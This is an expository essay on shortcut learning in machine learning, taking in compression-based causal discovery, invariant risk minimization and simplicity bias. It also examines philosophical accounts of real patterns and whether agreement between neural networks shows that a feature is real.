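Liang and colleagues compare the lengths of complete messages describing data from several environments. A mechanism that several environments share appears once in the message, which then refers back to it. One experiment had ten environments and 18 possible mechanisms for generating X. Choosing a mechanism separately for each environment takes about 42 bits. If the environments use only two mechanisms, the paper's formula gives about 18 bits for specifying which two and where each applies. With seven mechanisms, it gives about 43 bits, so sharing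 no longer shortens the message.

When each environment had only ten examples, the shortest message tended to use few mechanisms. As the number of examples per environment grew, the shortest message tended to use more mechanisms, just as a larger dataset favors a longer rule.

Another of their experiments used five environments in which X causes Y. Each environment has three parameters, and the 15 values include only eight distinct ones. An exact description in the reverse direction, from Y to X, would need 11 distinct values, so the causal description is shorter although both fit equally well. But with ten examples per environment, the shortest message used fewer than the true eight distinct values.

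Liang and colleagues' method works with correlations, and they don't claim that compression recovers true causes. The method's conclusions also depend on the code. A code that gives every distribution the same length favors none of them. With unlimited data, the bits needed to describe the model become negligible, so description length no longer distinguishes models that assign the same probabilities.

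### Training for invariance directly

Another approach is to train a network, without measuring description lengths, to find features for which the same final classifier is the best one in every training environment. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed this in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which also introduced the colored digits.

In the colored-digit task, a classifier that uses color should be 90% confident in one training environment and 80% confident in the other, so no single color-based classifier is best in both. A shape-based classifier can be, because shape is equally predictive in both environments. Requiring invariance therefore favors shape, although color predicts the training labels better.

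The practical version, IRMv1, adds a penalty for each environment, equal to the square of the rate at which the loss there changes as the network's outputs are scaled up or down. If color is right 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, a color classifier with the average confidence of 85% is off by 5 percentage points in each, which gives a penalty of about 0.0075 per environment. If color were right 86% and 84% of the time, the error would be 1 point and the penalty 25 times smaller. The penalty therefore does little to discourage shortcuts when the environments are alike.

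*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) found this pattern in simulated data. As the training environments became more similar, every method's errors grew, and IRMv1's grew especially sharply. The paper's own method, which extrapolates the penalty beyond the training environments, reduced one kind of error by up to about 72% compared with IRMv1. It also beat IRMv1 when there were more environments but little variety among them. Because the paper proposes a rival method, the reported improvement may be optimistic, but the penalty formula predicts the effect of similarity.

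*DivIL* (2025) points out that invariant risk minimization needs well-defined environment labels and training environments that represent the test environments. If the test environments are very different, the network can still learn a shortcut that happens to be stable during training. A strong penalty can also make the network discard invariant features, which the paper calls "over-invariance".

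*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) reports a more favorable result from adding a marker to handwritten digits in four training environments. The paper measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that a random example of one class gets a higher score than a random example of the other. The marker alone had an average AUC of 0.85 in training and 0.15 in the test environments, where its link to the label was reversed. For several training objectives, networks trained within a range of penalty strengths responded less to the marker but recognized clean digits almost as well as ordinarily trained networks.

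This range was broad when all four environments contained the same digit images and label errors and differed only in the marker. Real environments also differ in other ways, which makes it harder to tell which changes matter. The result supports training on varied data but doesn't show how many environments a network needs.

### When the simplest mapping is the intended one

Simplicity can also favor the intended structure. *Understanding Simplicity Bias towards Compositional Mappings via Learning Dynamics* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) studies *compositional* mappings, in which each part of the answer stands for one property of the input. Suppose a network has to give a two-digit code to each of four objects: a blue box, a blue circle, a red box and a red circle. A compositional mapping uses one digit for color and the other for shape, so the codes could be 00, 01, 10 and 11. Of the 24 ways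 to give the four objects different codes, eight are compositional. Ren and Sutherland show that compositional mappings have the shortest descriptions among all *bijections*, which are mappings that give every object its own code.

The difference grows quickly with the number of objects. *Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (2023) compares the number of bits needed to specify each kind of mapping. With ten colors and ten shapes, an arbitrary bijection takes up to about 525 bits. A compositional one takes about 45, because its description only needs a code for each color and each shape, plus which part of the answer represents color and which represents shape. A network that has learned such a mapping can give the right code for a red circle after seeing only red squares and blue circles.

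*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren's thesis, describes experiments with all 256 ways of assigning codes to the four objects, including those that give several objects the same code. In the default setup, networks learned mappings with shorter descriptions faster, with a correlation of about 0.65 between description length and learning time. The thesis attributes this to how examples affect one another. Training on the blue box also changes the answers for the blue circle and the red box, in ways that agree with a compositional mapping but partly conflict with other bijections. For a ResNet trained on images with the Adam optimizer, however, the correlation was negative (−0.51 when trained with the cross-entropy loss).

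The simplest mappings give every object the same code, and the networks learned these fastest. The networks learn a compositional mapping only because the training data include labels that the simpler mappings can't fit. If the training set contained only red boxes and blue circles, color alone would determine both digits, and a rule that ignored shape would be shorter than the compositional mapping. A single red circle would contradict that rule. New combinations of color and shape rule out the shortcut here, as new archives do for the birds.

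### Shortcuts that varied data don't remove

A shortcut that works in every training environment, such as a water background in all fifty archives, remains the shorter description no matter how many environments there are. Variety helps only if it changes the link between the shortcut and the label. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) makes two predictions for future tests. The first is that the invariances a system learns will depend on the kinds of change it has experienced, which the paper proposes testing by training identical networks with changes to the background, geometry or color. The second is that systems that can create their own variation, for instance by moving a camera, will rely less on shortcuts.

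A model that compresses well may also keep a separate shortcut for each archive if the intended rule is sometimes wrong. Suppose recognizing an archive and stating its shortcut takes 100 bits, the shortcuts never fail, and the bird rule is right 99% of the time. For 100,000 photographs, a message that uses the bird rule takes 10,079 bits. A message that uses separate shortcuts takes 2,000 bits if the photographs come from 20 archives and 100,000 bits if they come from 1,000. The bird rule therefore gives the shorter message only if there are more than about 100 archives.

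The size of each archive can matter more than the number of archives. Correcting the bird rule's mistakes takes about 0.081 bits per photograph, so in an archive with more than about 1,240 photographs, the corrections take more bits than the archive's own shortcut. If every archive is that large, adding archives never makes the bird rule the shorter description. A designer who wants compression to favor the bird rule should therefore collect a few photographs from each of many places. This agrees with Liang and colleagues' finding that the shortest message used more separate mechanisms as the number of examples per environment grew.

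So far the message has contained only the labels, with the receiver already holding the photographs. The causal principle applies to the labels and photographs jointly, so the message must now encode both. If the background matches the bird 95% of the time, stating this link saves about 0.71 bits per photograph when encoding the backgrounds. The link takes 40 bits to state, so it shortens the message for any archive with more than 56 photographs. The shortest description of fifty archives above that size would therefore contain the bird rule and all fifty shortcuts, about 4,000 bits of rules in total.

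Such a description helps a designer by separating the rule that holds in every archive from the links that hold in only one. The designer still has to choose which of them a classifier should use, because sorting birds requires the rule, while finding out which archive a stray photograph came from requires the links.

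## Whether compressibility shows that a pattern is real

The shortest description of fifty photo archives can contain both the bird rule and fifty separate links between birds and backgrounds, because each of them saves bits. Step 5 of the argument uses this to challenge the philosophical view that whatever shortens a description of the data is real. On that view, the link between water and water birds in one archive is as real as the anatomy of a duck. How much this matters depends on what the philosophers who hold the view require of a real pattern, and their requirements differ.

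### Dennett's bars of dots

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that beliefs are real in the way that patterns are, because talking about beliefs lets us predict what people will do with far less work than physics would take. He illustrates this with six frames of printed dots, each with ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which makes five black bars. The program that printed the frames also added random noise. The noise ratios for frames A to F were 25%, 10%, 25%, 1%, 33% and 50%, according to notes on an anthology by Bedau and Humphreys.

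Listing a frame dot by dot, as a *bit map*, takes 900 bits. The sender can instead describe the bars and then list the exceptions, which is a two-part code. Suppose the bars take 40 bits to describe (an invented figure) and the noise ratio is the share of dots that have the wrong color. The totals are then roughly:

| Frame | Wrong dots | Bits for the exceptions | Total with the bars |
|---|---|---|---|
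| D | 1% | 73 | 113 |
| B | 10% | 422 | 462 |
| A and C | 25% | 730 | 770 |
| E | 33% | 823 | 863 |
| F | 50% | 900 | 940 |

In frame F the noise has destroyed the bars, and mentioning them only makes the message longer. In frame E mentioning them shortens the message so little that a code needing 80 bits to describe them would save nothing.

Dennett counts a pattern as real when the data can be described in a way "more efficient than the bit map", even if nobody can find that description. He argues that transmitting a name for each frame, such as the letter F, saves no bits in general, because naming every possible frame of 900 dots would require names up to 900 bits long.

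Dennett also proposes a test based on betting. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a more complicated one and expects few. Both get rich betting on the next dot. Dennett concludes that both patterns can be real, and that the choice between them may depend on how much work each takes and how dangerous mistakes are. Astrology fails this test because astrologers have made money by selling their patterns but never by betting on them.

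### Ladyman and Ross add prediction

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross turned Dennett's idea into a general account of what exists. They define a real pattern by two conditions. First, it "is projectible", meaning it supports correct predictions about cases not yet observed. Second, it has a model that "carries information about at least one pattern" in an encoding with less logical depth than the bit map. *Logical depth* is the number of steps a computer needs to produce something from its shortest program. The second condition also requires that no physically possible device could project that pattern by computing information about another real pattern of lower logical depth.

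This last requirement is meant to exclude redundant patterns, but Suñé and Martínez argue in *Real patterns and indispensability* that it doesn't. They replace logical depth with Kolmogorov complexity and take "project" to mean "reproduce completely". Their example is a dataset made of two copies of a random string of 600 megabytes. The first 200 megabytes of that string are a real pattern, because they occur twice. Adding 200 megabytes of fresh random digits to that piece gives a 400-megabyte pattern that still passes, because only a pattern that reproduces the whole dataset could displace it, and such a pattern needs at least 600 megabytes. In the same way, the rule "water behind, water bird" followed by 500 random bits would count as a real pattern of the bird labels.

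Their replacement compares what two patterns contribute. A pattern Q is dispensable for a dataset D if there is another pattern P such that

K(D | P, Q) = K(D | P) and K(P) < K(Q).

K(D | P) is the length of the shortest program that outputs D when given P as input. A pattern Q is dispensable for a dataset D if there is a simpler pattern P and Q adds nothing about D to what P already supplies. A pattern is real if there is at least one dataset about which it carries information and for which it is not dispensable.

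McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, reads Ladyman and Ross's last requirement in nearly the opposite way. He thinks it leaves at most one real pattern in any dataset, because the most economical pattern disqualifies the rest. Suñé and Martínez's reading seems closer to the definition, which disqualifies a pattern only if a device can project the data from a simpler one. A rival pattern that only compresses the data better doesn't disqualify it. McAllister's reading would allow either the background rule or the bird rule to be real in a given set of bird photographs, but not both.

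### Testing the background rule

The background rule easily meets Dennett's criterion on the training photographs, where it reduced the message from 4,795 bits to 1,413 in the earlier example. The bird rule also meets it, at 2,387 bits, so both are real patterns in the labels. But each of Dennett's frames shows only part of a larger body of data, and the result for the background rule depends on which part is used. The table assumes that the sender adjusts the rule's stated accuracy to each body of data.

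| Photographs | Labels the background gets right | Bits saved per label |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 95% | 0.71 |
| Test set, half of the birds on the wrong background | 50% | 0 |
| Equal numbers of each | 72.5% | 0.15 |

On the test photographs alone, the background rule is no more real than the bars in frame F. If the sender keeps the original probability of 0.95, each test label takes about 2.2 bits, more than twice what a bare list needs. When the two sets are pooled, the rule is real again, because it saves about 1,450 bits across 9,590 photographs, minus the 40 bits needed to state it.

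When the background rule correctly labels every training photograph, the bird rule is dispensable for that dataset under Suñé and Martínez's definition, because it adds nothing and the background rule is shorter. The bird rule can still be a real pattern, because the definition requires only one dataset in which it is indispensable, and adding a few photographs of ducks on lawns would be enough to create one. But somebody who had only the training photographs would have no grounds for including the bird rule.

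Suñé and Martínez's definition requires datasets to come from actual empirical research, because otherwise anyone could make a random string real by constructing a dataset from two copies of it. They leave open exactly what counts as actual empirical research. The requirement might exclude Sagawa and colleagues' photographs, since the experimenters chose the 95% match. Excluding them wouldn't solve the problem, though, because many datasets with shortcuts come from ordinary collections, including the celebrity photographs in which gender predicted hair color.

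Whether the background rule is projectible depends on which unseen cases count. It predicts the labels of new photographs made in the same way but fails on photographs with random backgrounds. Ladyman and Ross don't specify the range of cases. According to McAllister, they require a pattern to be projectible from "a perspective that physics tells us could be physically occupied". A photographer who stays at the lake occupies such a perspective, and the background rule predicts very well from there. If the rule had to hold from every perspective that somebody could occupy, it would fail, because a photographer could also take pictures on a lawn.

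On Suñé and Martínez's account, one thing projects another only if it lets us calculate the other without error. The background rule predicts labels with 95% accuracy and the bird rule with 99%, so neither projects the labels. Any version of the criterion that counts the bird rule as a real pattern has to tolerate some noise, as Dennett's does, and specify how much.

### A real pattern of these photographs

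One possible conclusion is that Dennett's criterion has not failed here. It concerns patterns in a particular dataset, and the link between water and water birds is a pattern in this one, whether or not it holds for birds elsewhere. McAllister supports a more radical version of this view. He argues that because the world causes the whole of any dataset, every part of it must have causes, including the parts that a researcher sets aside as noise. Astronomers, for example, long ignored the lines that ozone in the atmosphere adds to the spectra of stars, although those lines carry information about the atmosphere. The link between background and bird also has causes, whether these are the habits of ducks, the habits of photographers or a program that pastes birds onto lakes, so a designer who finds it has learned something about how the dataset was made.

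McAllister's general argument has a weak point, because a total can have causes even when some ways of dividing it don't correspond to separate causes. A restaurant bill of 10 euros may consist of a soup for 4 and a salad for 6. We can also write the total as 3 plus 7, but nothing on the bill cost 3. McAllister's conclusion may hold for the background link, which has an identifiable cause, without holding for every pattern.

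A pattern can be real even if it holds only in some conditions. Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, points out that even the most successful theories fail in some domains or at some scales. Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, holds only approximately and only when the volume changes slowly. The background rule may likewise hold for lakes but not for lawns.

Unlike Boyle's law, the background rule comes with no general account of where it holds. Physicists can state when Boyle's law fails without checking each gas, and the kinetic theory of gases describes what happens instead. A biologist could do something similar for the birds by working out where ducks feed and when they come ashore. But if we can only say that the rule holds "in these 4,795 photographs", its domain is just a list of cases. On this first conclusion, then, the background rule can be real,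 but we can't infer from this that it will hold in the next archive.

In an interview with the University of Arizona College of Information Science, *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), Tyler Millhouse describes Dennett as adapting criteria for whether a pattern is present in data to assess whether it is present in the world. If the compressibility criterion applies only to data, it can't serve this larger purpose.

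### Real water and an accidental link

The rule "water behind, water bird" involves both the water in a photograph and a link between water and the kind of bird. Somebody might accept that the water is real but deny that it tells us much about the bird. Modeling water shortens the description of the photographs themselves, because a program that can draw ripples saves bits on every lake, including those with a land bird or no bird. The link shortens only the description of the labels, and only while water birds and land birds appear against water in the same proportions.

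A principle from Ladyman supports this division. He argues that scientists accept an object as real when independent kinds of measurement lead to it, across different scales and domains. The physicist Jean Perrin persuaded doubters that atoms exist by showing that several unrelated methods gave the same value for Avogadro's number, which relates amounts of a substance to numbers of molecules. Water passes this test because we can photograph it, weigh it or touch it. Ducks also pass, because anatomy, calls and genes all separate them from crows. The 95% link fails because it appears in only one kind of data from one source.

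Ladyman makes a related criticism of Dennett's main example, the Game of Life. This is a grid of cells that turn on or off according to one rule about their neighbors. Some groups of cells, called gliders, move across the grid while keeping their form. Dennett uses gliders to illustrate real patterns because we can predict them without computing every cell. Ladyman objects that gliders can be identified only in that one kind of data, whereas scientific objects bring together data from many sources. Because the same rule applies everywhere on the grid, the Game of Life also has nothing like an archive with its own photographers, so the example hides the difficulty that shortcuts raise.

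However, separating the thing from its links is difficult. Ladyman holds that objects are inseparable from the regularities they take part in, as electrons are from the laws that govern them. If water is nothing more than its stable relations to other things, we can't discard all its links and keep the water, but we can discard one, because water has many others. Some shortcuts lack even these other links. A bright pixel that somebody added to an image to mark its class is a real pixel, but it belongs to no wider kind of thing.

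In *Really Real Patterns* (2022), Millhouse proposes a different criterion, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as an instance of the pattern. When the pattern fits the system well, a short program can compute the interpretation. This makes Dennett's account more strongly realist, because the criterion depends on the system as well as on the length of a message.

In the bird example, though, the proposal doesn't obviously favor the intended rule. A short program can find water in a picture, but finding a duck's bill and feet takes a much longer one. The interpretation "water bird wherever there is water" is both short and faithful in 95% of the training photographs. Its faithfulness falls to 50% when the backgrounds are random, so requiring faithfulness rules out the shortcut only if the system we interpret includes water birds on lawns.

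### Prediction instead of compression

A third response uses prediction instead of compression as the test of whether a pattern is real. Ladyman writes that there are "no real things without projectibility". Compressibility would then be a by-product, because any rule that keeps predicting better than chance eventually saves more bits than it takes to state. But a rule that compresses one collection can fail on the next, as the test photographs show.

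Dennett's own betting test already suggests this. Suppose Jones bets on the background and Brown bets on the bird. Jones expects to be right 95% of the time, so he risks 10 dollars to win 1 and gains 45 cents per bet on average. If the backgrounds become random, he loses 4.50 dollars per bet on average, while Brown, who is right 99% of the time, still profits from the same bets. Dennett allows two conflicting patterns to be equally real when each bettor sometimes beats the other and there is no order in these victories that either could use to improve. But on the roughly 240 training photographs in which the background doesn't match the bird, Brown wins nearly all the disagreements, and those photographs have an obvious feature in common that Jones could use to improve. A shortcut with exceptions therefore fails a condition that Dennett places on equally real patterns. If a shortcut never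 fails in training, the bettors have nothing to disagree about.

McAllister rejects projectibility as a test of what is real. He argues that every dataset contains every pattern at some noise level, so a pattern that fails to project is only noisier in the new dataset than in the old one. On this view, the background rule has 5% noise in the training set and 50% in the test set. Its failure corrects our estimate of its noise but doesn't show that nothing in the world corresponds to it. Any noise threshold for counting a pattern as real would be arbitrary, so it couldn't decide what exists. He adds that the order in which we made our predictions couldn't matter once we had collected every observation that science will ever make.

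However, the data, not a convention, determine the noise level at which a pattern stops saving bits. For a label with two equally common values, that level is 50%, where the background carries no information about the label. Below 50% the background saves some bits, and above 50% the opposite rule does. McAllister is right that being real would then come in degrees, or at least that many very noisy patterns would count as real. He is also right that a single successful prediction doesn't show what caused it.

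His objection to compression as a criterion is more damaging. He imagines a dataset in which a genuine causal structure gives the shortest description. We can then rearrange the other causes to produce a second dataset in which a bogus pattern compresses better, although the genuine structure is still there and has the same effect. Sagawa and colleagues did something similar with their bird photographs. They left the birds unchanged, and their choice of backgrounds to paste behind them determined which rule gave the shorter code.

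McAllister also denies that projectibility can use knowledge of physics to fix the range of cases, because the criterion is supposed to identify the world's structures before we know what they are. This requirement may be too strict. A biologist who suspects that a pattern depends on the background can photograph ducks on lawns without a finished theory of birds. She has to decide which changes to try, and Dennett's account gives her a reason to try them. He argues that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of the kind he is concerned with, such as people's beliefs, has found a causal power, and that we can test such powers by varying one thing and watching another. Replacing the lake with a lawn doesn't change the bird, so the water in the picture predicts the label without affecting it. Not every predictive pattern, then, is a causal power.

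### The shortest description of everything

The last possibility is that the criterion was always meant to apply to all data. Dennett doesn't require anyone to be able to find the shorter description, and he calls his frames windows on "an indefinitely larger world of further data". On this view, a shortcut is only a product of a small window. A pattern is real if it would appear in the shortest description of the whole world, and that description would not contain the rule "these backgrounds mean water bird" in its original form.

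A weaker version of the archive's shortcut would survive in a broader collection. Suppose that the background matched the bird in 75% of all the world's bird photographs. A rule based on the background would save about 0.19 bits per label, or 189,000 bits over a million photographs. The savings would come from the fact that water birds spend much of their time near water, a real regularity that the shortcut in the archive exaggerated. If the birds themselves were also described, this fact would help to predict where they are but would no longer be needed to identify them, as in the causal descriptions of photographs and labels together.

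This view also makes the choice of language less important. Translating between two languages adds a fixed length, which could change which of two bird rules is shorter but is tiny compared with a description of everything. Suñé and Martínez report a similar reply to the worry that an odd choice of machine could make any data look patterned. The reply is that the machine only has to be small enough.

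Nobody has all the data the criterion requires, and even a learner that did couldn't compute the shortest description. The criterion would therefore define what it means for a pattern to be real without giving a person with one archive a way to find out whether a pattern is. It might also count too many patterns as real, because an accident that held throughout the history of the world would shorten the description as well as a law would. Philosophers' standard example is that no sphere of gold is a mile wide, which may be true everywhere without being a law of nature.

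Suñé and Martínez's definition goes to the other extreme, since a single dataset is enough to make a pattern real. In the bird example, one archive makes the shortcut real on their definition, while the archive of everything makes only the modest regularity real. Both positions are coherent, but someone training a network needs something in between, because they need to know whether the rule will hold where people will use it.

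### Whether agreement between learners is a better test

If no one can inspect the whole world's data, perhaps many learners with different data could stand in for it. Two hypotheses about neural networks encourage this idea. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, called one of them the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The hypothesis is that most physical systems have a short summary containing nearly everything about them that matters far away, that humans use these summaries as their everyday concepts, and that a wide range of learners will arrive at approximately the same ones.

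A gas illustrates the first part. The motions of its individual molecules have almost no predictable influence on the other side of the room, but its temperature and pressure do. "Duck" and "pond" would be similar summaries. If we know that an animal is a duck, for example, we also know something about its eggs, calls and offspring. The rate at which ducks and ponds appear together in one archive has little influence outside it, so the hypothesis gives no reason to expect different learners to share it unless they learn from that archive.

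In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same way of representing the world. A *representation* is the set of numbers that a network computes for an input, and two networks agree if they treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. They found that image models that did well on many tasks agreed more with each other, and that better language models agreed more with image models. They suggest three causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find a good shared representation, and simplicity bias steers networks toward the simplest representation that fits the data.

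The first cause corresponds to the earlier calculation in which more archives made the bird rule the shorter description. The third cause is the problem, since networks that agree because they all prefer simple functions will also agree on a simple shortcut whenever their training data contain one.

How strongly agreement between networks supports a feature being real depends on how often they would also agree on a shortcut. Suppose networks agree on a feature 90% of the time when it reflects a real pattern in the world and 10% of the time when it's an accident of the data. Agreement then multiplies the odds that the feature is real by nine. If a shared bias makes networks agree 90% of the time in both cases, agreement leaves the odds unchanged.

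Several findings suggest that the second case is common. Hermann and Lampinen compared the representations of networks that started from different random weights. Networks trained on an easy feature represented the images more consistently from run to run than networks trained on a hard one, so the consistency of a representation partly measures how easy its feature is. They also found that trained networks resembled an untrained network more than they resembled networks trained on a different task, so some similarity between networks comes from their design rather than from training.

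Shah and colleagues found that a feature shared by several networks can also be a shared weakness. A small change to the inputs, almost entirely to their simplest feature, made one network fail on most of them. The same change caused errors in other networks trained on the same data, because they relied on that feature too. Comparing only the networks' answers would have shown excellent agreement. The same is true of the false rules in Krestnikov's experiments, since models that learn a coherent error will agree about it.

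Defenders of the convergence hypotheses can answer that the experiments with digits and slabs used a single narrow task, while their claim is about models trained on large amounts of varied data, where no shortcut works throughout. This is a fair reply, but it means that the evidence that a pattern is real comes mostly from the variety of the data and less from the agreement of the models. A hundred networks trained on one archive would provide little more evidence than one network would.

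Agreement between learners is also stronger evidence when the learners differ more. Perrin's case for atoms was convincing because his methods had little in common apart from the number they measured. Most networks share much of their design, their training method and often their data. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this concern, noting that researchers and hardware favor certain kinds of model. Experimenters could choose learners whose preferences differ, such as networks with unusual activation functions or networks trained with Muon as well as SGD. In the bright-pixel experiments, those two optimizers led networks to rely on different features, a sign that at least one of the features depended on the method.

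Recent tests give mixed support for convergence. The highest agreement that Huh and colleagues measured between a language model and an image model was about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether that was a lot or a little. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that common measures of similarity rise with network size even without real agreement. After a correction for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbors remained, including between image and text models. This is still evidence that the models have learned some common structure, since the two kinds of model receive very different inputs. But people choose what to photograph and what to mention in captions, so their habits could appear in both.

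Shared errors offer a more direct test, because a feature of the world can't explain why models agree on a wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models erred independently and evenly, the figure would be one third. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some questions may contain a tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key, so a bias in the models may not explain all of this agreement. Still, the models most likely to converge on the truth are also likely to make the same mistakes.
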